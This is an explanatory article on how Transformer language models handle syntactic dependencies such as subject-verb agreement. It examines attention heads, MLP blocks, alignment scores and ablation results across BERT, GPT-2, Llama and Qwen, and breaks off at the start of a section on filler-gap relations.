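# How syntactic dependencies are computed in large language models as scale increases

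## Syntactic dependencies and the parts of a Transformer

A syntactic dependency is a grammatical link between two words of a sentence, such as the link between a verb and its subject. Large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it, get these links right most of the time, although nobody programs rules of grammar into them. Almost all of them use the Transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A Transformer has two main kinds of parts. Attention heads copy information from one word's position to another's, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at a single position. Researchers want to know how much each kind contributes to computing syntactic dependencies, and whether this changes with scale, meaning the number of parameters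 in the model. One hypothesis is that larger models rely less on attention for some links. This hypothesis is less precise than it sounds, as tracing one sentence through a Transformer will show.

### One sentence and its links

In the unfinished sentence "The key to the cabinets is", the verb is singular because its subject, "key", is singular. The plural noun "cabinets" is right next to the verb but has no bearing on its form. Linguists call such a noun an attractor because people sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake. Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, studied errors like "The cost of the improvements have not yet been estimated" by giving speakers the beginnings of sentences to complete. Wagers, Lau and Phillips examined why a wrong verb, as in "The key to the cabinets are on the table", disturbs readers less when an attractor comes before it.

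Most work on language models takes its labels for grammatical links from Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme that covers many languages. Each link, or dependency relation, joins a governing word to a dependent and carries a label. Universal Dependencies' *nsubj* page defines the nominal subject as the noun phrase that passes the usual grammatical tests for subjecthood and, in an active clause, names the doer. If the example goes on "The key to the cabinets is rusty", its main links are these:

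| Word | Role | Link |
|---|---|---|
| key | singular subject | nsubj, dependent of "rusty" |
| to | preposition | case, dependent of "cabinets" |
| cabinets | plural attractor | nmod (nominal modifier), dependent of "key" |
| is | verb that must match "key" | cop (copula), dependent of "rusty" |

When a form of "be" joins a subject to a description, Universal Dependencies attaches the subject to the description, so "key" and "is" have no direct link. In "The car is red", for example, the subject relation runs from "red" to "car". In "The key to the cabinets opens both doors", the subject is linked directly to the verb. A study that counts how often attention matches the nsubj label and a study of the choice between "is" and "are" can therefore measure different pairs of words.

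Agreement requires one word's form to match a feature of another, and here the verb must match the subject in number. Researchers also often study filler-gap relations and negative polarity items. In a filler-gap relation, a word such as "who" stands at the front of a clause while its usual place in the clause is empty, as in "Who did you see at the library?", where the gap follows "see". Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar expression to license them. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) contrasts "No students have ever lived here" with the unacceptable "Most students have ever lived here".

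Researchers test all three with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. Some pairs keep the subject and change the verb, and the model passes if it gives "The key to the cabinets is" a higher probability than "The key to the cabinets are". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) vary the subject instead. The model must prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". This test is stricter, since a model that always favours "is" fails every pair.

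The standard collection is *BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It holds 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, in 12 broad categories, and in each pair one sentence is acceptable and the other is not. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, scored 81.5% according to Millière, against 88.6% for individual people. A program generated the sentences from templates that linguists wrote, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the result for its low structural variety and implausible meanings. ("There was bound to be a fish escaping" is one of the acceptable sentences.)

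### Inside one layer

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the example, we count each word as one token. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and the residual stream at that token's position starts as this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention heads and MLP blocks read from the stream and add their outputs to it. If an early layer adds a marker for "singular" at the position of "key", the marker stays there for later layers unless some component cancels it.

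Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. The model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position. In the example, the prediction therefore depends on what the stream at "cabinets" contains after the last layer. "Cabinets" is plural, but the singular noun that determines the verb's number is three positions earlier.

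An attention head can bring it over. From the stream $x_t$ at each position $t$, which the layer first normalises to a standard size, the head computes three shorter vectors: a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, a key $k_t = W_K x_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V x_t$. The matrices $W$ come from training. (The key vector is a technical term and has nothing to do with the cabinets.) *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the key vector to a label on the information at a position and the value to the information itself. The head then multiplies the query at "cabinets" with the key vector at every position up to and including "cabinets". It divides each product by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, because the products otherwise tend to grow with $d$ and make training harder. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

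$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Last, the head takes the average of the value vectors with these weights, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at "cabinets". Vaswani and colleagues write the central part of the computation for all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices:

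$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For example, suppose the scores at "cabinets" are 1 for the first "The", 4 for "key", 0 for "to", 0 for the second "the" and 2 for "cabinets". The softmax then gives "key" a weight of about 0.82, "cabinets" 0.11 and the other three words a combined 0.07. Most of what the head adds at "cabinets" is therefore information from the position of "key".

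That information may not include the noun's number. Elhage and colleagues stress that the position a head copies from, which depends on queries and keys, is separable from what it copies, which depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$. A head can put nearly all its weight on the subject and copy something about its meaning rather than its number. Attention weights alone show where a head takes information from, but not what information it takes.

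Each layer runs many attention heads in parallel and adds up their outputs. The original Transformer had 8 heads per layer. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in all.

The MLP block comes next. In its original form it is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position. The first matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its length, the $\max$ sets negative entries to zero, and the second matrix shrinks it back. Each entry of the expanded vector is one neuron. Later models use smoother functions than $\max$, but the layout is the same, and so is the property that matters most here: the block applies to every position separately, with the same weights.

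### What only attention can do

Attention is the only operation in a standard Transformer that moves information between token positions, according to *Sightline* (2026), a work on tracing data flow through applications built on language models. Normalisation and MLP blocks act within a position. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) makes the same point by ruling out the MLP. A general layer could mix positions, but the MLP's matrices multiply the vector at each position separately.

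If every attention head were switched off, a Transformer would make identical predictions for the word after "The key to the cabinets" and the word after "The keys to the cabinets". Both phrases end with the same token in the same position, and every remaining operation acts on one position at a time. This would be true regardless of the number or size of the MLP blocks, which hold most of a Transformer's parameters. MLP blocks cannot link two words by themselves, so the subject's number can affect the verb only through attention.

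Some recent hybrid models depart from the standard design by replacing part of their attention with state-space layers. The argument fails for these models because state-space layers also carry information along the sequence.

MLP blocks can still do much of the computation before and after the link. Yao and colleagues break agreement into three steps: registering the subject's number, moving it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favouring the matching form there. Only the second step requires attention. An MLP block at "key" can compute "singular" from the word alone, and an MLP block at "cabinets" can turn a "singular" that has already arrived into a higher probability for "is". This division fits the usual picture in interpretability research, in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform features and retrieve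 facts (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

To find out whether a particular component matters, researchers remove its contribution and measure the damage. This is ablation. They can replace a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many sentences, which leaves the component's typical contribution in place and erases what was specific to this sentence. Yao and colleagues do the latter and measure the agreement gap $G$, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong verb, averaged over sentences. The necessity of a component $C$ is the share of the gap that disappears with it:

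$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G - G_{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G}$$

A value near 1 means that the model no longer prefers the right verb without $C$, and a value near 0 means that removing $C$ made no difference. In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) instead ablate a head by making its attention weights uniform, so that it still copies information from earlier tokens but no longer selects among them. They leave the weight on the first token unchanged because decoder-only models often put a large share of attention there whatever the sentence, a pattern known as an attention sink, and disturbing it could cause damage unrelated to grammar.

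### Four meanings of "relies less on attention"

If only attention can move information between positions, the MLP blocks of a larger model cannot take over the work of linking words. The claim that larger models rely less on attention must then mean something else, and it has four possible readings. The first three concern how attention moves the information, and only the fourth implies that less information needs to move between positions.

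(a) *No single head matches the relation.* In a small model, one head at "cabinets" might put most of its weight on "key", while in a larger model no head might do so. The usual measure is an alignment score, the share of word pairs in a given relation for which a head's strongest attention falls on the right partner. Sashida and colleagues report the best head's score for each relation in several models. For the oblique relation, which links "sat" to "chair" in "He sat on the chair", the score is 0.405 in GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters), 0.311 in Llama 3 8B and 0.266 in Qwen3-8B (about 8 billion each). For the link between a noun and its preposition, the larger models score higher, with 0.737 in Llama and 0.486 in Qwen compared with 0.463 in GPT-2 XL. The three models also differ in training data and design, so neither pattern is strong evidence about the effect of scale.

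Attention heads can also score low and still move information well, because the score depends only on which word gets the largest weight. For example, if five heads each give 0.4 of their weight to the first "The" and 0.3 to "key", all five score zero on this pair, but together they can carry several copies of the noun's grammatical number.

(b) *Removing heads does less harm.* Suppose that two heads at "cabinets" both copy "singular" from "key". If either one is ablated, the model still predicts "is", so each head looks dispensable although the model needs at least one of them. Removing the heads together would expose this redundancy. Sashida and colleagues came close to such a test in GPT-2 XL. Flattening the 10% of heads that best matched the oblique relation lowered the BLiMP score by 1.35 percentage points. Flattening the 10% that best matched the two-step path from a verb through its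 oblique noun to the preposition ("sat" to "on") lowered it by 4.81 points. Flattening both sets lowered it by 7.11 points, more than the 6.16-point sum of the separate losses. An excess would be expected if the sets were partly redundant, but this one is less than a point, on a benchmark that covers much more than these two relations.

A single head is a smaller fraction of a model with thousands of heads than of one with a hundred, so removing it may do less harm for that reason alone. The number of heads also does not always increase with the number of parameters. In Pythia, a family of openly published models, the 410-million-parameter version has 384 heads and the 1-billion-parameter version has 128.

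(c) *The information travels earlier or through other words.* A head in an early layer could copy "singular" from "key" to "to", and a head in a later layer could copy it from "to" to "cabinets". No head would then attend from "cabinets" to "key", but the number would still arrive entirely through attention. In models with sliding-window layers, which set all attention beyond a fixed distance to zero, information about a distant subject may have to pass through intermediate words in those layers. A researcher who examined only direct connections, or only the upper layers, would wrongly conclude that attention no longer carried the information.

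The alignment scores for two-step paths hint at such relays but are easy to overrate, as the example shows. The path from "key" through "cabinets" to "to" is a common type, and the best heads match it far better than they match the single link between "key" and "cabinets" (0.764 against 0.423 in GPT-2 XL, and 0.829 against 0.451 in Llama 3 8B). But "key" and "to" are adjacent, so a head that always attends to the previous token would match this pair without any sensitivity to grammar. When Sashida and colleagues left out adjacent words, the scores for the path fell to 0.373 and 0.415, slightly below those for the single link. A previous-token head could still carry out the first step of a relay, but its alignment score is not evidence that it does.

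(d) *The prediction depends little on the distant word.* A model can predict "is" after "The key to the cabinet" without using "key". Early in training, at steps 256 and 512, the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues tested preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, so they were right on that sentence and wrong on "The keys to the cabinet". By step 2,000, the median accuracy on such pairs was 96.9% across ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter model. The plural sentence is needed to tell the two stages apart, because a model can get the singular one right at both.

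Stored word statistics can have the same effect. Elhage and colleagues show that a Transformer with no layers, and hence no attention, can learn only how often one token follows another. These statistics would be a poor guide in the example, since "are" is likely after a plural noun such as "cabinets", but they would work well on some BLiMP items. "Rachelle had bought that chair" differs from its unacceptable partner only in having "chair" instead of "chairs" directly after "that", so the frequencies of "that chair" and "that chairs" could be enough to tell the sentences apart. A larger model might also store statistics about longer strings, but an MLP block can use those only after attention has gathered the words of the string at one position. Even then, the model has less need for the distant word but still uses attention over short distances as before.

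### The evidence so far

Distinguishing these interpretations requires experiments on models of several sizes, preferably with interventions on the model. The literature has not focused on such experiments. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntax in Transformer language models up to the end of July 2025, with 3,074 separate results. Only 19% used interventional methods such as ablation, and the rest were purely observational. Observation can show that no head's weights match a relation, but it can't detect redundancy, because two heads that copy the same information look alike whether the model needs both, one or neither.

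The choice of models is a second problem. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounts for 30% of the results in the review, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. These models are small by present standards. They are also bidirectional, which means they receive the whole sentence at once, and they learn by filling in hidden words. In BERT, a head at the verb's position can attend directly to "key" on the left and "rusty" on the right. A decoder-only model has to predict "is" at the position of "cabinets", before it receives the verb. The specialised heads that researchers found in BERT for several relations may therefore have no counterparts in the models that people now use. Of the studies in the review, 59% covered only bidirectional models, 28% only left-to-right ones and 13% both. English also dominates, with 69% of the papers covering only English and 91% including it.

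Larger models and models with more training data tend to score higher on BLiMP, though Graichen and colleagues found results above a billion parameters only for left-to-right models. A higher score is compatible with all four readings. Of the 140 papers on the internal workings of models, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, though the tendency to publish positive findings may have raised that figure. The reviewers tried to combine what those papers found about how models process syntax, but gave up because sorting the papers by method and grammatical phenomenon left groups that were too small and too mixed to compare. Sorting them by model size as well would make the groups even smaller.

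## Attention heads that link syntactically related words

Most of the evidence on individual relations comes from the alignment score, which measures how often a head's strongest attention matches the links in an annotated corpus. Researchers can compute it for any relation and any Transformer without additional training. But the score also depends on the distance between the words, the amount of attention that goes to the first token, and the researchers' counting method, all of which can vary between models or studies.

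### Scoring a head against a parsed corpus

In "The key to the cabinets opens both doors", the subject relation links "opens" to "key". To score a head of a decoder-only model on this pair, a researcher finds the largest of the head's attention weights at "opens". The result is a hit if that weight falls on "key" and a miss if it falls anywhere else, such as on "cabinets". The researcher repeats this for every subject in the corpus.

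Models split some words into several tokens, while the corpus labels whole words. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) therefore summed the attention to a word's tokens and averaged the attention from them, which keeps the weights from each word summing to 1. Later studies follow the same rule.

Let $D_r$ be the set of pairs in relation $r$, with the later word at position $i$ and the earlier one at position $j$. If $A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, the score is

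$$\hat{\jmath}^{(l,h)}_i = \arg\max_{j \le i} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}, \qquad \text{score}(r) = \max_{l,h}\ \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(i,j)\in D_r}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\hat{\jmath}^{(l,h)}_i = j\right]$$

The outer maximum picks the best head for the relation, which favours models with many heads. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which studies how such heads form in BERT during training, also combines the best heads' scores for all relations into a single figure. That figure does not show differences between relations.

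The formula is the one Sashida and colleagues use for decoders. In BERT, each pair has two attention weights, one in each direction, and they count a hit if either one picks out the partner. They also ignore each word's attention to itself in BERT, which the decoder formula includes. Having two chances at each pair instead of one should alone make BERT's scores higher than a decoder's.

A high score may have nothing to do with grammar. Determiners usually stand just before their nouns, so a head that always attended to the next word would match many of them. Clark and colleagues therefore report a fixed-offset baseline, the best result from always guessing the same distance. With the dependent at position $d$ and its governing word at position $g$, it is

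$$\text{base}(r) = \max_k \frac{|\{(d,g)\in D_r : g-d=k\}|}{|D_r|}$$

The gap between a head's score and this baseline is more informative than the score itself.

### Specialists in BERT

Clark and colleagues scored the 144 heads of BERT-base on newspaper text with labels from Stanford Dependencies, the scheme from which Universal Dependencies grew. Some of their results, in percent, were:

| Relation | Best head | Fixed offset |
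|---|---|---|
| determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| object of a preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| nominal subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| clause marker, such as "that" | 50.7 | 14.5 |
| noun compound | 70.4 | 70.2 |

The heads for direct objects and prepositional objects did far better than choosing the word at any fixed distance. The subject head did better by a much smaller margin, and the head for noun compounds scored 70.4%, no better than guessing the next word. Across all relations, the best single head reached 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the word to the right.

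Attention heads contain more syntactic information together than individually. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to find each word's governing word from the attention weights of all heads, using word embeddings (vectors that represent the words' meanings) to determine how much weight to give each head for each word. It was right for 77% of words. Some of the accuracy comes from the embeddings themselves, but the classifier beat a network that had only the embeddings and the distances between words.

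*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, using Universal Dependencies labels. The best heads found 86.4% of objects and 60.7% of subjects, while always guessing the word at the most common distance found about 40% of each. For adjectives, the best head was only slightly better than this baseline, at 84.0% against 78.7%. A BERT with random weights stayed below 23% on every relation, so the match comes from training.

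Some BERT heads track particular syntactic relations, but no single head captures syntax in general. Researchers tested whether any head could parse whole sentences by treating its attention weights as the strengths of possible links between words. They then computed the maximum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words into one tree with the greatest total weight. The trees were barely better than a trivial tree in which every word attaches to its neighbour on one side, even though the procedure received the correct root of each sentence and the trivial tree did not.

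RoBERTa has the same architecture and capacity as BERT-large, but it was trained for longer on more data and performs better on a wide range of tasks. Yet in Htut and colleagues' results, its best heads scored lower than those of the uncased BERT-large on 14 of 15 relations. RoBERTa scored 74.4% on determiners, against 96.3% for BERT-large, and 69.3% on objects, against 86.4%. When Htut and colleagues extracted the links from the spanning trees instead, RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on the four relations they compared. A better model of the same size can therefore have lower alignment scores, and which of two models scores higher can depend on how researchers extract the links.

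### The first token

GPT-2 small has as many attention heads as BERT-base, but *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) found that 57% of GPT-2 small's attention fell on the first token of the sentence. Some heads put more than 97% there. Vig and Belinkov called this null attention, because other tokens seemed to attend to the first one by default when nothing relevant came earlier.

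In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to [SEP], a marker at the end of each text segment. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues suggest that the marker serves as a "no-op", a place to put attention when the head's function does not apply. They also calculated that, from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to [SEP] would hardly affect the model's error.

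According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key vector is short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the token receives a large attention weight. Its value vector is also short, so a head that attends mostly to the first token adds little to the residual stream, which helps explain why so much attention there can be harmless. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that attending to the first token is useful because it keeps the model from mixing the information at different positions too much.

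However, the first token can seriously confound the alignment score. Suppose a head at "opens" gives 0.6 of its weight to the first token, 0.3 to the subject "key" and 0.1 to everything else. Nearly all of the head's output may come from "key", but the score still counts it as a miss. Clark and colleagues and Htut and colleagues excluded BERT's special tokens, and Vig and Belinkov excluded the first token. Sashida and colleagues don't exclude it in their decoder formula. They argue that the sink has limited impact on a score that depends only on which word ranks first. This is true if the sink shrinks the other weights in proportion, but not if the first token itself ranks first. Barbero and colleagues found that depth and context length influence the sink, and larger models tend to be deeper. Alignment scores could therefore fall with size because more attention goes to the first token,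 even if the way models handle grammar doesn't change.

With the first token out of the way, Vig and Belinkov measured the share of a head's attention that connects grammatically related words:

$$\text{DepAl} = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i} \alpha_{i,j}(x)\,\text{dep}(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i} \alpha_{i,j}(x)}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}(x)$ is the attention weight between two tokens of sentence $x$, and $\text{dep}$ is 1 if a dependency joins them and 0 otherwise. Unlike the alignment score, this measure also counts weights below the maximum. The share was highest in the middle layers. But the head with the highest share in GPT-2 small, 0.42, attends to the previous token regardless of syntax. Its pattern hardly changes from one sentence to the next, and 42% of neighbouring token pairs in the corpus have a dependency between them. The share therefore has to be compared with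 a baseline to show whether a head tracks syntax.

### One-step links and two-step paths in decoders

Sashida and colleagues applied the method to three larger decoders, GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, with BERT for comparison. They used the English Web Treebank, a corpus of web text labeled with Universal Dependencies. Besides single relations, they scored paths of two or three links, such as obl+case, which runs from "sat" through "chair" to "on" in "He sat on the chair".

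| Relation or path | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nsubj (subject) | 0.365 | 0.371 | 0.370 | 0.671 |
| mark (clause marker) | 0.461 | 0.487 | 0.403 | 0.697 |
| case (preposition) | 0.463 | 0.737 | 0.486 | 0.893 |
| obl (oblique) | 0.405 | 0.311 | 0.266 | 0.313 |
| obl+case | 0.711 | 0.695 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| obl+case, no adjacent words | 0.566 | 0.488 | 0.563 | – |

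The decoders score low on subjects. In the corpus that Htut and colleagues used, always guessing the most common distance finds 40.4% of subjects, more than the best head in any of the three decoders finds here, though the comparison is rough because the corpora differ. A score of 0.37 could come from a head that always attends to the previous word, which is the subject in phrases such as "I think" and "they left". Sashida and colleagues do not report a fixed-offset baseline, and they recomputed some scores without adjacent words but not those for subjects. In Llama, excluding adjacent words lowers the score for the case relation only from 0.737 to 0.680, which suggests that adjacency accounts for little of that score.

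A preposition matches its verb much better than the noun does. Part of the reason is distance. "Sat" and "on" are neighbours, while "sat" and "chair" are three words apart. Based on Sashida and colleagues' frequencies, about 48% of the obl+case pairs in the corpus are adjacent, so a head that always attended to the previous word would score 0.48. Without those pairs, obl+case still scores clearly higher than obl in all three decoders (0.566 against 0.407 in GPT-2 XL), though a head that always attended two words back could account for some of what remains. The path from a verb to the conjunction before a second verb, conj+cc, loses its lead in the same test. In Llama 3 8B it scores 0.519 with adjacent words and 0.361 without them, against 0.478 for the single link between the two verbs.

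The paper suggests that predicting the next word favours short links of this kind. At "on", the model has to predict what follows, and knowing that the verb was "sat" narrows the possibilities. BERT does not have to predict the noun before seeing it, yet it scores 0.688 for obl+case against 0.313 for obl, a gap about as large as the decoders', so next-word prediction cannot be the whole explanation. Next-word prediction also limits what the score can show about agreement. In a decoder, the subject score measures attention from the verb back to the subject, but the model had to predict "opens" or "open" one step earlier, at "cabinets". Even a head with a perfect subject score would act too late to affect that prediction, and could only help with the words after the verb.

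### Flattening the heads

None of these scores shows that a model uses what its heads attend to. Sashida and colleagues acknowledge this objection and cite two results that support it. Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that changing attention weights often has little effect on a model's output, and Hassid and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the weights with averages only slightly reduces pretrained models' performance. The second finding suggests that the precise weights, which are all the alignment score takes into account, often matter less than they seem to. It doesn't show that attention is dispensable, since a head with average weights still moves information between positions.

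Variation between models supports the same conclusion. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* compared 25 BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. According to Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, it found no significant correlation between a model's overall alignment score and its BLiMP score, so models with sharper syntactic heads were not reliably better at grammar.

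A stronger test is to intervene. For each relation, Sashida and colleagues took the 10% of heads with the highest alignment scores and flattened their attention, except for the weight on the first token. With that token at position 0, the new weights at position $i$ are

$$A'_{i0} = A_{i0}, \qquad A'_{ij} = \frac{1-A_{i0}}{i}\quad (1 \le j \le i)$$

If a head at "cabinets" gives 0.6 of its attention to the first "The" and splits the rest equally among "key", "to", "the" and "cabinets", each of those four words gets 0.1.

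They then measured two things: accuracy on BLiMP, and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must predict the last word of a passage and needs more than the last sentence to do so. The losses for GPT-2 XL, in percentage points, were:

| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| top 10% for obl | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| top 10% for obl+case | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

Flattening the same number of random heads caused smaller losses in every case, so the alignment score picks out heads that matter more than average. The same pattern appeared for most of the nine relations tested. The exception was parataxis, a loose link between clauses, as in "Just go here, it's simply amazing". No decoder head matches it more than 20% of the time, and flattening the best ones did about as much harm as flattening random ones.

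The function of these heads is less clear. Few of BLiMP's contrasts depend on oblique nouns, and the experiment does not test the oblique relation itself. The loss on LAMBADA is also several times the loss on BLiMP, which is hard to reconcile with a purely grammatical function. One possible explanation is that the obl+case set includes many previous-token heads, since many of its pairs are adjacent. Models rely on such heads for much besides grammar. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, depend on heads in lower layers that record which token came before, and the missing word in LAMBADA has often occurred earlier in the passage. Sashida and colleagues did not test this explanation.

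In Llama 3 8B, the selected heads had less of an advantage over random ones on LAMBADA. Qwen3-8B is about as large and shows the usual contrast, so the Llama result is not clear evidence that larger models spread the work over more heads.

A low score for the best head also may not mean that attention has lost the relation, because the heads together can carry more information than any one of them. *Decoding Probing* (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable sentences in minimal pairs, using GPT-2 XL's attention as input. Most of the single heads it examined gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) below 0.8, while all heads together gave more than 0.9. Some of that gain may come from the advantage of having more inputs rather than from information spread across heads.

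### Meaning in syntactic heads

A head may match a relation because it responds to grammar or because it responds to which words tend to go together. McGee and Blank (2024), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They found specialist heads in BERT-base and GPT-2 small, including some in GPT-2 small that scored well above the fixed-offset baseline (81.6% against 40.6% for direct objects). They then tested each head on 50 pairs of sentences that shared a structure but differed in plausibility, such as "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture" and the implausible "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor".

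In the second sentence, "visitor" is an implausible direct object. If the head tracked only grammar, "visitor" should attend to "showed" as strongly as "sculpture" does in the first sentence. Attention between the related words was lower in the implausible sentences in six of seven cases, all except BERT's head for indirect objects. In four of the seven, attention also rose for the lure, the word whose meaning would fit the relation. For direct objects in implausible sentences, both models' heads gave more attention on average to the lure than to the real object.

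The result rules out the explanation that these heads work by distance. The verb and its object are in the same positions in the two example sentences, so a head that worked by distance would have given the same weights in both. But McGee and Blank point out that implausible combinations are also rare in training text, so the heads may respond to how predictable a combination is rather than how plausible it is. They propose testing sentences that are plausible but surprising, such as "the guide showed the visitor a cyanotype" (a kind of photographic print).

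Alignment scores from ordinary text probably overstate how well a head tracks grammar, because grammar and meaning nearly always agree there. It is unclear by how much, since McGee and Blank measured average attention and not the share of hits. The effect should be largest on material like BLiMP, where many sentences have odd meanings. The heads may still be useful for syntax. A head computes its attention weights from the residual stream, which holds both a word's meaning and its grammatical role, and both help the model predict text.

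### Do the scores change with size?

Comparing the three decoders does not settle this question. From GPT-2 XL to the 8-billion-parameter models, the score for obl falls, the score for subjects stays the same, and the changes for case and mark depend on which larger model is used. For case, Llama and Qwen differ by 0.25 although they are the same size, while Qwen and GPT-2 XL differ by only 0.02. The models also differ in training data and context length, and the two newer ones use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. This sharing may limit how far heads can specialise. The larger models also have fewer heads, with 1,024 in Llama 3 8B and 1,152 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 1,200 in GPT-2 XL.

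The only comparison within a family is between BERT-base and BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters. Sashida and colleagues give both models' scores for eight relations and six paths, and 11 of the 14 are higher in the larger model. The score for subjects rises from 0.590 to 0.671, for mark from 0.650 to 0.697, and for xcomp, which links "going" to "get" in "going to get better", from 0.720 to 0.834. Parataxis falls from 0.262 to 0.232, the path acl+mark, from a noun to the "that" of its clause, falls from 0.848 to 0.831, and the path xcomp+mark falls by 0.001. The overall increase is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, if "relies less on attention" means that no single head matches the relation. However, the comparison covers only two models, both small and bidirectional, and the larger one has 384 heads to choose from instead of 144.

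Training data also affects alignment scores, so a comparison of model sizes would have to hold the data fixed. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained a small BERT from scratch on datasets of different sizes, with five runs for each. The overall alignment score stayed low on small datasets, then rose sharply over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes. Models as large as Llama have probably all passed that range, but RoBERTa's lower scores suggest that further training can lower the score again.

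Nobody seems to have published such a relation-by-relation comparison for decoders, although the GPT-2 and Pythia families would allow it. Aoyama and Wilcox computed an overall alignment score for Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but they used it to find when syntactic heads appear during training, at about 512 million tokens, not to compare the finished models.

The apparent steep decline in subject matching from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL may come from differences between studies. McGee and Blank report a head in GPT-2 small that matches 66.9% of subjects, while Sashida and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL's best head matches 36.5%. The studies used different corpora and labels, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since BERT-base scores about 0.6 on subjects in both. A difference in how the studies treat the first token could produce a gap this large in GPT-2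 without affecting BERT. If the decline were real, it would also have to stop at GPT-2 XL, because the 8-billion-parameter models have the same score. Running one procedure on both GPT-2 models would settle the question with little work.

Kimura, Oseki and Sugawara (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison in decoders, though they use a different measure. Their Japanese paper, whose title translates as *Internal Operations for Long-Distance Syntactic Dependencies in Language Models*, compared GPT-2 small with GPT-2 large on four constructions: negative polarity items, reflexives such as "himself", wh-questions and clefts ("It is the man that ..."). They used activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one sentence into the model's run on another, to measure how far the prediction shifts toward the one for the first sentence. For each construction, they examined where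 the ten heads with the strongest effect attend.

In GPT-2 small, the ten heads favoured the word where the dependency starts in all four constructions, though their average attention weight on it was only 0.06 to 0.11. In GPT-2 large, the heads for polarity items and reflexives mostly attended to a noun inside the relative clause, which cannot grammatically be the partner. The heads for wh-questions and clefts did not attend strongly to either word. The paper infers that the larger model handles these two constructions mainly with other components, such as MLP blocks.

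That inference goes too far, and the paper notes that it did not examine the other components. MLP blocks cannot carry "which man" from the front of a question to the verb, so some attention head must. Ten heads are 7% of those in GPT-2 small but only 1.4% of the 720 in GPT-2 large, where the information may pass through other heads or through words in between. The results for polarity items and reflexives are also hard to interpret, because GPT-2 large preferred the wrong sentence on polarity items and GPT-2 small did so on reflexives. Both models chose correctly by a wide margin on wh-questions and clefts, so the difference in attention there is more credible.

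## How models link a question word to its gap

In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the filler, and the gap is the empty place after "liked", where an object would usually stand. With "that" instead of "who", the clause needs an ordinary object, as in "The man knows that the teacher liked her". A model should therefore expect a full stop after "liked" in the first sentence and a word such as "her" in the second, and the only clue is whether "who" or "that" appears three words before "liked".

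Filler-gap relations are easier to study than subject relations because the model makes its prediction at "liked", so a head that brings information about "who" to that position can affect that prediction.

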